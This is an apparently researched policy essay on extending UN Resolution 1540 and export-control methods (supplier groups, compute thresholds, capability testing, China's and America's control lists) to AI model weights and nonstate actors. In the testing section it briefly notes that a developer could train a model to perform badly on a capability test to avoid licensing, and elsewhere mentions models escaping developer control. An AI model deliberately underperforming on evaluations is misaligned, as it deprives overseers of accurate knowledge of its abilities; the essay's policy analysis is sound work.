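The duties in paragraphs 1 to 3 have no end date. The Council renews only the Committee's mandate, although governments often speak of renewing the resolution itself. The mandate first ran for two years. The Council extended it in 2006 and 2008, then for ten years in 2011. Two short extensions followed while the pandemic delayed a review. Resolution 2663, adopted on 30 November 2022, extends the mandate to 30 November 2032 and provides for a full review of implementation by the end of 2027.

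It is hard to tell how much difference the duty itself made. Malaysia, where a factory had made centrifuge parts for Khan's network, passed a general export control law in 2010 and could cite the resolution as a reason, but the United States had also been pressuring it for years. A binding text probably works best in such cases, where officials or allies who already want a law can argue that the country has no choice.

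### The dispute over the Council as legislator

States normally make international law by consenting to treaties. The UN Security Council usually responds to a particular crisis, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. In Resolutions 1373 and 1540, it instead set general rules for every country, with no named offender and no time limit. Many lawyers regard this as legislation, and they disagree about whether the UN Charter permits it.

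Matthew Happold argued in *Security Council Resolution 1373 and the Constitution of the United Nations* (2003) that the Council's powers are for dealing with specific threats, and that it exceeded them when it laid down general and abstract rules against terrorism. Daniel Joyner made a similar argument against Resolution 1540 in *Non-proliferation Law and the United Nations System* (2007). A second, political objection is that fifteen governments made law for more than 190, and that five of the fifteen can block any rule they would not like to follow themselves.

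Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, welcomed the new practice in *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002), provided the Council used it prudently. The most careful defence is Stefan Talmon's *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005). The Charter's phrase "any threat to the peace" does not require the threat to come from a named country, and its list of measures short of force is only a list of examples. Talmon still accepts that the rules must serve peace and security and be proportionate, and that in practice they will work only if they reflect what most states want.

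Governments also argued in the Council chamber over whether the Council should legislate. In April 2004 India warned that lawmaking under Chapter VII could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly, where every member has a vote. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, also objected to its legislating. It voted for the resolution anyway, but said it would never accept inspections of its nuclear facilities.

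The text supports Talmon's side more strongly, and later practice has mostly done the same. The large majority of states have reported to the Committee instead of contesting its authority. In 2014 the Council used the same method again to require states to criminalise travel abroad for terrorism. However, no international court has ruled on the question, and states may have accepted Resolution 1540 mainly because they objected to so little of what it prohibited. Hardly any government thinks private citizens have a right to own nerve agent, and most had already joined treaties against it. A resolution on AI would have no such treaties behind it and would concern products that private companies lawfully make and sell, so Talmon's requirement of proportionality would be much harder to satisfy.

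### The peaceful-use objection

When the Council discussed the resolution on 16 March 2026, China and Pakistan objected that nonproliferation controls hinder access to technology for peaceful purposes. The complaint is older than Resolution 1540. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the chemical and biological treaties also promise members access to peaceful technology. Poorer members regard this access as what they were promised in return for giving up the weapons. They then found that a few rich exporters had agreed among themselves, outside any treaty, on what to sell and to whom. In 2021 China took the complaint to the General Assembly, which adopted China's resolution on peaceful uses despite opposition from the United States and many of its allies.

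Supporters of the controls cite paragraph 5, in which the Council stated that nothing in Resolution 1540 alters rights under the three treaties. They add that a state has the right to nuclear energy only while it keeps its promise not to seek weapons. They also argue that a licence requirement is not a ban, and that an exporter may sell more readily to a country whose own controls make diversion less likely.

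These replies work well for Resolution 1540 and less well for the supplier groups, whose members can refuse a sale without giving the buyer a way to appeal. The resolution and the groups are hard to separate in practice, because states that want to comply with the resolution usually copy the groups' lists.

For AI the objection is stronger. A hospital can do without highly enriched uranium, but it might write letters with the same general model that somebody else uses to write malware. Chinese officials already describe AI cooperation among a few countries in these terms. Asked on 16 November 2026 about a declaration on AI by the United States and nine other countries, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles around it, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

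### Does Resolution 1540 already cover AI?

The resolution doesn't mention AI, but parts of it apply to some uses of AI, most clearly in autonomous weapons. The Council defined "means of delivery" as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and are "specially designed for such use". One reading, which seems right, is that this already covers an autonomous system designed for that purpose, such as a drone built to find a crowd and spray it with sarin. States would then have to outlaw private possession of the drone and control its export.

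The resolution's definition of "means of delivery" is also narrow. It covers only systems specially designed to deliver these weapons, which excludes an ordinary crop-spraying drone and a general model that can navigate. Most of the worry about AI and biological or chemical weapons concerns an earlier stage, when someone is still working out how to make the biological or chemical agent.

"Related materials" is a more promising phrase, because it includes technology that could be used to design or produce a weapon. A model that gives expert help with pathogens could fit that description. But the definition covers only technology that a treaty or arrangement already controls or that a state has put on its own list. If one country listed the weights of such a model, it would have to secure them and control their export, but a neighbour that hadn't listed them would not. In 2016 the Council went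 a little further in Resolution 2325, which encouraged but did not require states to control intangible transfers (transfers by electronic means, teaching or conversation) of technology useful for these weapons. Sending model weights over the internet would be an intangible transfer.

The ban on assistance in paragraph 2 applies whatever tools the helper uses. A chemist who knowingly uses a model to help a cult make nerve agent is assisting the cult, and an AI company that knowingly offered the same help would be too. The position is different when a company answers a disguised question without recognising it, which is the usual problem with hosted access.

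Some authors therefore want the Council to amend Resolution 1540 so that it names AI. In practice this would mean a new resolution, which needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. It could use the existing Committee, reporting system and network of national contact points. But it would cover only AI that contributes to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It would not cover cyberattacks, for which the case for denial is strongest. It would also leave out the theft of a general-purpose model by someone with no plan to build a weapon, and accidents in which a model escapes its developer's control.

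Resolution 1540 defines a nonstate actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of a state. Private companies that enrich uranium fall outside this definition because they do so under a government licence. But most AI developers need no licence to train a model, so on a strict reading OpenAI and Moonshot AI are nonstate actors, as are nearly all of their customers. If a resolution on AI copied the definition and barred nonstate actors from possessing powerful models, it would outlaw the industry. The resolution would instead have to prohibit particular acts, such as theft, or require governments to license developers first.

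### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The permanent members wrote most of Resolution 1540 before anyone else saw it, and a resolution on AI would similarly need at least the United States and China to agree. Their talks began when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a promise on this subject on 14 May 2026, during President Donald Trump's visit to China. He counted the plan among the trip's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in a newsletter on AI safety in China. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of its scope.

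The two governments had not formally discussed AI risks for about two years. Their previous dialogue, in May 2024, led later that year to a shared position that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons.

Three Chinese experts were open to the subject in May. In the same newsletter, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University named the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to nonstate actors as one of the most pressing AI risks. She called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and recommended narrow topics such as technical exchanges on safety testing. Her colleague Sun Chenghao included terrorist misuse among the risks that the two countries should assess together. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepted cooperation on cyberattacks and incident reporting, with conditions: China would not submit to technology reviews that the United States had designed alone, poorer countries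 had to have a say, and security should not become an excuse for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. None of the three speaks for the government, but Cai's conditions closely resemble China's official complaint about export controls.

Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks in the United States. Negotiators who work mostly on tariffs may not be the best people to design a regime against terrorists, although they meet regularly and have direct access to both leaders.

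President Xi Jinping was in Washington that week. The two governments' statements after the summit, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit them to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither statement's passage on AI mentions nonstate actors. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement kept "AI".

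The governments also did not explain what the channel was for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. After the summit, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested three subjects for November: agreeing on how to classify AI risks, settling which incidents to report and how quickly, and involving more countries. Its examples of incidents involved models that run out of control or escape, rather than thieves or terrorists.

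Bessent said on 10 November that the next meeting would be used to advance the dialogue, share methods of testing advanced models and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a longer account of the same speech, reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

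The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xi called for coordination against the security risks of AI and for keeping it under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent told an American broadcaster that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish minimum guardrails, but it comes from a news aggregator and neither of the fuller accounts supports this claim. None of these accounts describes a separate session of the AI dialogue or mentions nonstate access.

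China, Russia and the United States also signed a joint declaration that day. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), but AI and nonstate actors are absent from the text. President Vladimir Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported.

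Bessent's own description in May is still the only clear public commitment to keep AI from nonstate actors. Since then the talks have turned to accidents, testing and military command. Neither government has publicly said it would use an incident channel to report stolen weights, but such a channel could still help if both agreed to do so, because a quick warning would give the other side time to look for copies on its own networks.

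### Could the Council do the same for AI?

A broad resolution on AI has little chance at present. Trump does not want more guardrails, and China does not want rules that restrict open-source models. Mistrust is another obstacle. Bessent praised the agreement on military AI, but in the same interview he argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. The Council would also have to find that the spread of certain models threatened the peace before it could order anything under Chapter VII. It had called the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons such a threat as early as 1992, twelve years before Resolution 1540.

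A serious attack could change this quickly, as one did in 2001. Unless somebody had already prepared a modest text, the Council might rush to adopt a sweeping one.

The United States and China would probably gain most from such a resolution, because their companies hold most of the models worth stealing and every other country would be obliged to help protect them. If the rules made it harder to publish weights, companies that keep theirs private would gain an advantage over those that publish them. Poorer countries would have to write laws about models they do not own. In return they would get some protection from cyberattacks, which could be valuable to those with weak defences, but they would have good reason to ask for more, such as access to the models for their hospitals and security teams.

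Binding every state would also serve a different purpose for AI than it did in 2004. Chemicals, germs and brokers were everywhere, so any country could be a source. Frontier models come from very few countries, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the places where one could be stolen. But a thief could run the stolen copy in any country with a suitable data centre, so a universal duty is most useful against people who receive and use stolen models.

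A minimal resolution could contain five provisions:

1. No state may help a nonstate actor to steal the weights of a covered model, or give it weights that the state itself has stolen.
2. Every state must make it a crime to steal such weights and to knowingly possess, sell or run stolen copies.
3. States whose companies develop covered models must require those companies to secure the weights and report thefts promptly.
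4. Every state must name a contact point that can receive a warning and ask local data centres to look for a stolen copy.
5. Nothing in the resolution restricts lawful research, trade in AI services or the use of models that their developers have chosen to publish.

The hardest part is defining a covered model. A fixed threshold of training compute would be simple, but it would go out of date as training became cheaper. A test based on dangerous abilities would last longer, but governments would have to agree on how to measure them. The Council could leave the definition to national authorities, as it did with "appropriate" and "effective", but a careless government could then decide that it had no covered models.

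Such a resolution is feasible for unreleased weights, since every government already understands laws against theft, and it would be worth having. It would not stop a skilled thief, and a state that sponsored a theft would deny it, but it would leave criminal groups fewer places to openly sell or run a stolen model.

An AI resolution modeled on 1540 would, by design, do nothing about published weights. To keep those weights from terrorists, the Security Council would have to ban publication in every country, and China would almost certainly veto that. Even if China allowed the ban, it would come too late for models already on the internet.

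Whether to cover hosted access is harder to decide. Requiring providers everywhere to check the users of their most dangerous services would help, because an attacker whom one company turns away can look for a laxer one abroad. But under a standard as vague as "appropriate" and "effective", the laxer provider could go on much as before. The Council would do better to leave hosted access out of the first resolution and add it once the main providers have agreed on what a proper check involves.

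The Council could take a smaller and easier step in the review of Resolution 1540 due by the end of 2027. It could ask states to treat AI models as related technology if they give substantial help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This would not cover cyberattacks, but it would not require a new committee or a new theory of the Council's powers.

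## Deciding what goes on a control list

A state that wanted to treat some AI models as related technology would have to describe them on its control list. Licensing officials would struggle to apply a phrase such as "powerful models", so the entry needs a measurable property that rises with the danger and a threshold above which an exporter must have a licence. The entry then exempts harmless uses, and a catch-all control covers whatever the entry misses.

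### Where the numbers come from

In 1987 the G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime, a supplier group. The strictest entry on its control list covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The founders took 500 kilograms as the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres as the shortest range that would matter in a small theatre of war such as Korea. Members normally refuse to export anything that meets both thresholds.

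Manufacturers design missiles to fall just under such limits. Russia's export version of the Iskander has an advertised range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. Chemical and biological warheads can also be much lighter than nuclear ones, so in 1993 the members agreed to refuse to export missiles of any size if they believed the buyer meant to arm them with one of these weapons.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list includes aluminium alloy in tubes or solid cylinders more than 75 millimetres across if its tensile strength, the pull it can take before it breaks, is at least 460 megapascals. Strength matters because a gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it inside a tube, and a faster tube separates more. A thin spinning tube bursts when its wall speed reaches about √(strength/density), which is roughly 405 metres per second for an alloy at the threshold and 340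 for the most common structural aluminium. The strength threshold therefore keeps most building material off the list, and the diameter threshold excludes narrow tubing.

An item that meets the threshold would suit a centrifuge, but the buyer may want it for something else. In 2001 Iraq tried to import about 60,000 tubes, 81 millimetres across and made of a listed alloy. In 2003 the US government cited them to the Security Council as evidence of a nuclear programme. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had wanted them for ordinary artillery rockets.

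For chemicals, the useful parameter is often concentration. The Australia Group lists sodium fluoride because it can be used to make nerve agents, but it is also an active ingredient in toothpaste. The American and European lists, which follow the group's, exempt consumer goods in retail packaging and mixtures that contain 30% or less sodium fluoride.

The group sets no minimum quantity for pathogens, because they multiply, but it does set a minimum size for fermenters, the vessels used to grow them. Members lowered that minimum from 100 litres to 20 in 2002, after the attacks of 2001 made them more worried about terrorists. A threshold low enough to cover the equipment a state's weapons programme needs can be far too high to cover what a small group needs.

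### Slow amendments and the catch-all

Supplier groups mostly amend their lists once a year, by consensus, and each member then has to change its own rules. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The Australia Group added 24 more precursors to its list in early 2020, including ingredients for Novichok agents. The United States added them to its own list that June, 27 months after the attack.

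Software has taken longer. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the supplier group for conventional arms and dual-use goods, listed tools for building and controlling "intrusion software", programs that break into computers. When the US government proposed a rule to implement the listing in 2015, security researchers objected that the wording would stop them from reporting flaws to companies abroad. The group exempted such reports in 2017, and the US rule took effect only in March 2022.

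A government acting alone doesn't necessarily update its control list faster than a group of governments would. Covington's *China revises catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export* (2023) reports that after updating its technology list in August 2020, China did not publish a draft of the next revision until December 2022, and adopted the final version a year later. Such delays do less harm with nerve agents than with AI, because chemists rarely invent a new family of nerve agents, while AI developers release better models every few months.

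Catch-all controls are meant to cover items that control lists miss. In the 1980s Iraq equipped much of its weapons programme with machine tools and parts that were not on any list or fell just below a threshold. The United States and Germany responded around 1991 by requiring a licence for any item, listed or not, if the exporter knows, suspects or has been told by the government that it is for a prohibited weapon. The Australia Group added a catch-all to its guidelines in 2002.

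The fastest method in export control is to tell the exporter, because an official only has to send a letter. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the US Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The rest of the catch-all depends on what the exporter knows. An honest seller has no reason to suspect a broker with a good cover story, and a dishonest seller can avoid asking. American rules count wilful blindness as knowledge, but prosecutors still have to prove it.

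For AI, a catch-all could work when a company gives a copy of its weights to a named customer. It can do very little when weights are posted for public download, because the publisher never learns who the recipients are.

### Know-how and published information

Lists also cover the technology needed to make or use many of the listed goods. An engineer can export this technology by sending an email, sharing a folder or teaching a lesson. The United States also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. These transfers don't pass through customs, so governments rely on company records, audits and informers.

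Nearly every list exempts information that is already public. Scientists could hardly work without this exemption, and requiring a licence can't make a paper secret again once thousands of people have read it. The exemption doesn't settle whether a government may require a licence to publish. The Dutch government required one in 2012, when the virologist Ron Fouchier wanted to publish experiments on how H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between mammals. He applied under protest and got the licence. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds.

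American export rules mostly do the opposite, since publishing software or technology without restrictions removes it from control. Of the two, only the Dutch approach could cover an open-weight model before its release.

### How publication defeated the encryption controls

Until the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could easily export encryption products only if the keys were short, generally 40 bits. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. The limit was meant to let American intelligence agencies read foreign messages while preventing most other people from reading them.

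Faster computers made the threshold obsolete. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 machines. Finding a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found one in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

Publication did more damage to export controls on encryption. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, because the government did not restrict the export of books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. The State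 Department had made the same odd distinction in 1994, when it allowed the export of a cryptography textbook but not of a floppy disk containing the code printed in it.

In 1999 a federal appeals panel sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, and held that his source code was protected speech. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules first. Foreign competition had also weakened the government's position. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries that year. From January 2000 American companies could sell consumer encryption of any strength to most of the world after a technical review.

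Critics consider the controls a clear failure. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute this to knowledge spreading through academic papers and open-source software, and to industry pressing for change. They say the usual lesson is that export controls work poorly on software that anyone can copy at almost no cost, and that open-weight models raise the same problem.

Defenders reply that the government wanted to keep the encryption in ordinary products weak, which it largely did for most of a decade, and never expected to keep the mathematics secret. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption, and recommended relaxing them gradually rather than abolishing them. But web software kept its weak "export-grade" modes long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many browsers and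 websites to use them.

The defenders are probably right about the delay, but it was poorly suited to stopping terrorists because it affected people who used whatever encryption came with their software. From 1991 onwards, a terrorist who wanted something better could download PGP.

Unreleased weights are in one respect easier to control than encryption. A competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published paper, but no one can reproduce a frontier model from a paper without the compute to train it. The encryption case is therefore a serious warning about trying to control published weights, but a much weaker one about weights that a developer keeps to itself.

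### The American entry for model weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, tried to add model weights to its control list. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created classification 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporting them would have required a licence, which officials would normally have refused for destinations outside 18 allied countries. The entry also covered foreign models trained on chips made with American technology.

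The bureau called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because government experts expected models trained with that much compute to make dangerous activities significantly easier. It left out weaker models because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have been useless. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had used the same threshold for reporting, and a lower one, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Khlaaf and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that almost no existing model reached the order's thresholds.

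The bureau wanted to examine every application closely, partly because a single leak could give a terrorist organisation permanent use of a model.

The exemptions were broad, covering hosted access and all published weights. The bureau judged that the benefits of published weights outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company could also train a published model further without a licence, using up to 25% of the original training operations or 2 × 10^25 operations, whichever was greater. That is enough to teach a model a great deal about a specialised and dangerous subject.

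One exemption covered closed models no more capable than the best published one. This built foreign availability into the entry, since there is little reason to steal a model when one at least as good is free. It also meant that any developer in the world could narrow the controls by publishing a stronger model.

There are no licensing decisions or prosecutions under the entry, so it can be judged only by its wording. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly concerns chips in foreign data centres, formally rescinded the earlier rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, confirms that 4E091 itself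 was removed. The government can still send letters to individual companies.

### China's draft list

China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export controls on 16 October 2026. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of 14 technologies and require licences for the other 26. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI.

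Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the thresholds. The core technology of a large model would need a licence if it meets any one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 operations of training compute
- at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights
- performance among the top ten models in the world.

Officials can check a parameter count from the size of the file, but a small model may be more capable than a large one. A condition based on ranking keeps up with the frontier without amendment, which suits a country that wants to protect its lead. It makes much less sense for preventing terrorism, because a model that drops to eleventh place is as dangerous as it was the day before.

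The draft has separate tests for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. One test would require a licence for the technology behind an agent that can plan a chain of at least 20 subtasks and complete at least 90% of them. This measures ability directly, but it would cover a good travel-booking agent as well as a hacking tool. Two other entries are closer to the actual danger. One would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and the other would require a licence for technology that uses AI to find software flaws. Defenders also need to find flaws, so the second entry could have the same problem as the Wassenaar entry.

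According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would not apply to technology that is already public, or to access through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Three models with more than 2 trillion parameters illustrate the exemption for public technology. Rong explains that Kimi K3 and the open version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max would be exempt because their weights are public, while Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 would be covered.

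The rules for future releases are less clear. The commerce ministry promised "simplified licensing" for open-source exports, so a company may need permission before it first publishes a restricted model. If that permission turns out to be a formality, the list will restrict sales to known customers more tightly than releases that nonstate actors can download. Baidu, for example, would need a full licence to install its model for one foreign bank, while a rival could release a similar model to the public.

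The draft seems mostly meant to keep technology from rival countries, since it mainly restricts sales of technology, changes of company control and the installation of unpublished models abroad. Rong traces it largely to the case of Manus, a Chinese agent developer that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before Beijing blocked the deal. The commerce ministry also gives misuse as a reason, including software that could attack critical infrastructure.

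Public comments closed on 15 November, but companies have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared. DeepSeek and MiniMax did so within a week, according to 上游新闻's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026). Interim registration is a sensible answer to slow amendments, because the government at least learns what is leaving while it settles the final text.

### How fast a compute threshold ages

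The missile regime's 500-kilogram payload threshold has lasted because the weight of a crude warhead hardly changes. The relationship between training compute and danger is less stable. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of k each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train will take 10^26 / k^t operations after t years.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain per year. At exactly threefold, performance that requires 10^26 operations would require 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years later. Their 95% range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which gives a requirement between 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25. The data end in 2023, and the rate in 2026 is probably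 higher.

The fall in the compute needed matters most for small groups. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, training with 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, and training with 3.7 × 10^24 costs about $5 million. Aum Shinrikyo spent several times that smaller sum on its chemical plant. The cult would still have needed people who could run the training, but a list with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered the model they produced.

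Lowering the training-compute threshold by a factor of three every year would solve this in principle, but it would soon require licences for products that hundreds of companies make. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had already counted more than thirty models trained with over 10^25 operations by mid-2025.

In 1996 the United States required a licence to sell computers that exceeded 7,000 million theoretical operations per second to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary machines kept overtaking the limit, and by 2002 the government had raised it to 190,000 million. Ordinary business pushes AI thresholds up in the same way, but better training methods also reduce the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. As a result, no single threshold can exempt ordinary business and still cover dangerous models for long.

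### Testing what a model can do

The alternative is to list models by what they can do in a test. Testing can be quick. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published an assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability seven days after Moonshot announced the model, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. In one exercise, the model tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's browser. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws on average. In another, it completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

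An entry could therefore cover any model that completes such an attack in at least half its attempts. This test would stay useful for longer than a compute threshold. It would include a small specialised model as well as a huge general one, but exclude a large model that is good only at poetry.

Ten attempts are too few for a legal threshold, though. At 95% confidence, one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate between 0.3% and 45%, and six in ten with a rate between 26% and 88%, so the ranges overlap. Testers can run more attempts, but they can't be sure they have seen everything a model can do. A developer that wants to avoid a licence could train its model to do badly on the test, and a thief could later add tools or training that raise its score. Testers also can't test a model until it exists, and by then someone may already have stolen it.

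Training compute measures a model's danger less accurately than testing does, but it gives earlier warning. Developers plan how much they will use before training starts, and officials can check that amount against chip orders and electricity bills without access to the model. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler rightly argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that governments should use compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve closer examination. A developer that plans to exceed the compute threshold would have to secure the model's weights and submit the model for testing, and the results would determine whether exporting it needs a licence. Officials should review the threshold every year.

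A list of this kind could work for unreleased weights because few companies hold them, a transfer usually has a known recipient, and a catch-all provision could cover small biological models below the compute threshold. The list would specify which weights a developer has to guard and make it an offence to send them abroad without a licence.

A control list that covered open weights would have to require developers to get a licence before publishing them, as the Dutch government did for Fouchier's paper. The United States has so far avoided even a mild version of this requirement. Its framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models exempted open-weight ones, although Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* in August that officials were considering including them. A mandatory test before publication would be worth the burden only for the few models near a dangerous threshold, and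 only if other countries with capable developers also required one.

Control lists are poorly suited to hosted access, because the same model answers both harmless and harmful requests and its provider may change it every few weeks. A list could name abilities that a provider is barred from offering to unknown customers, such as completing a network attack unaided. Most of the work would still be identifying the customers.

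## Getting all suppliers to refuse

During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq bought ingredients and equipment for chemical weapons from companies in several Western countries. A United Nations investigation exposed the trade, and in response fifteen participants founded the Australia Group in 1985, as Brockmann recounts in *The Australia Group at 40* (2025). The exporting countries had different rules, so a buyer refused by one could try another. The Australia Group and three similar supplier groups exist to get the other governments to refuse as well.

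### How the four groups work

| Group | Covers | Members | Russia | China | India | If another member has refused the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) | Nuclear and related dual-use goods | 48 governments | In | In | Out | Consult it before selling |
| Australia Group (1985) | Chemical and biological goods | 42 countries and the EU | Out | Out | In | Consult it before selling |
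| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Missiles, drones and their parts | 35 countries | In | Out | In | Consult it before selling |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | Conventional arms and other dual-use goods | 42 countries | In | Out | In | May sell, but must report it |

Members agree on guidelines and lists by consensus and put them into national law, but each government makes its own licensing decisions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) says it has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes its documents, and the United States runs its information-sharing system. Australia permanently chairs the Australia Group and supplies its small staff.

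The rule against undercutting requires a government that denies a licence for a listed item to notify the other members. If one of them later receives an application for the same sale, it must consult the first government before approving it. It may still approve the sale, but it will know about the earlier denial and have to defend its decision to the government that refused.

The rule has two gaps. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) apply it only to an "essentially identical" export, which means the same chemical or germ, or similar equipment, going to the same named recipient, so it doesn't cover an order from a new company set up by the same buyer. The rule also excludes refusals made under a catch-all control, although many governments consider them in practice. Both gaps would help a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which bought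 through its own companies.

Refusals can also count against a whole country. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2012) told members to be especially restrained with sensitive nuclear exports to any state where companies or other bodies were under active refusal notices from more than one member.

Wassenaar has the weakest rule. A member that approves a sale another member has refused in the past three years only has to tell the rest within 60 days. The rule is weak because of the group's history. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, Wassenaar replaced COCOM, a Cold War committee of 17 states in which any member could veto another's sale of listed goods to the Soviet bloc. The new group admitted Russia and gave up the veto.

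The system also depends on governments sending the notices. *Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the United States had failed to notify the Australia Group of 27 refusals between 1996 and 2002.

### When terrorists became a target

All four groups began with states in mind but now name terrorists too. Wassenaar's members added terrorist groups and individual terrorists to their founding document in December 2001. The Australia Group followed in June 2002 with tougher controls and its first formal guidelines (press release reproduced by the Acronym Institute). The Nuclear Suppliers Group extended its scope to nuclear terrorism in 2002, according to its slides (2026). After the 2001 attacks, the missile regime (MTCR) also added to its *Guidelines for Transfer* the aim of limiting the risk of controlled items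 "falling into the hands of terrorist groups and individuals".

The Australia Group's text is the most practical of the four. It requires licensing officials to consider the risk that an item will reach terrorists, the role of any brokers, and whether the customer can store it securely. In the other groups, the change affected their stated purpose more than their procedures. The Nuclear Suppliers Group still reports that almost all its members' refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside international inspection.

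### Studies of whether the groups work

Researchers cannot easily test directly whether supplier groups work, because the refusal notices are confidential and there is no world without the groups to compare with. Most have instead tested the groups' underlying assumption that a country's chance of getting a weapon depends on what others will sell it.

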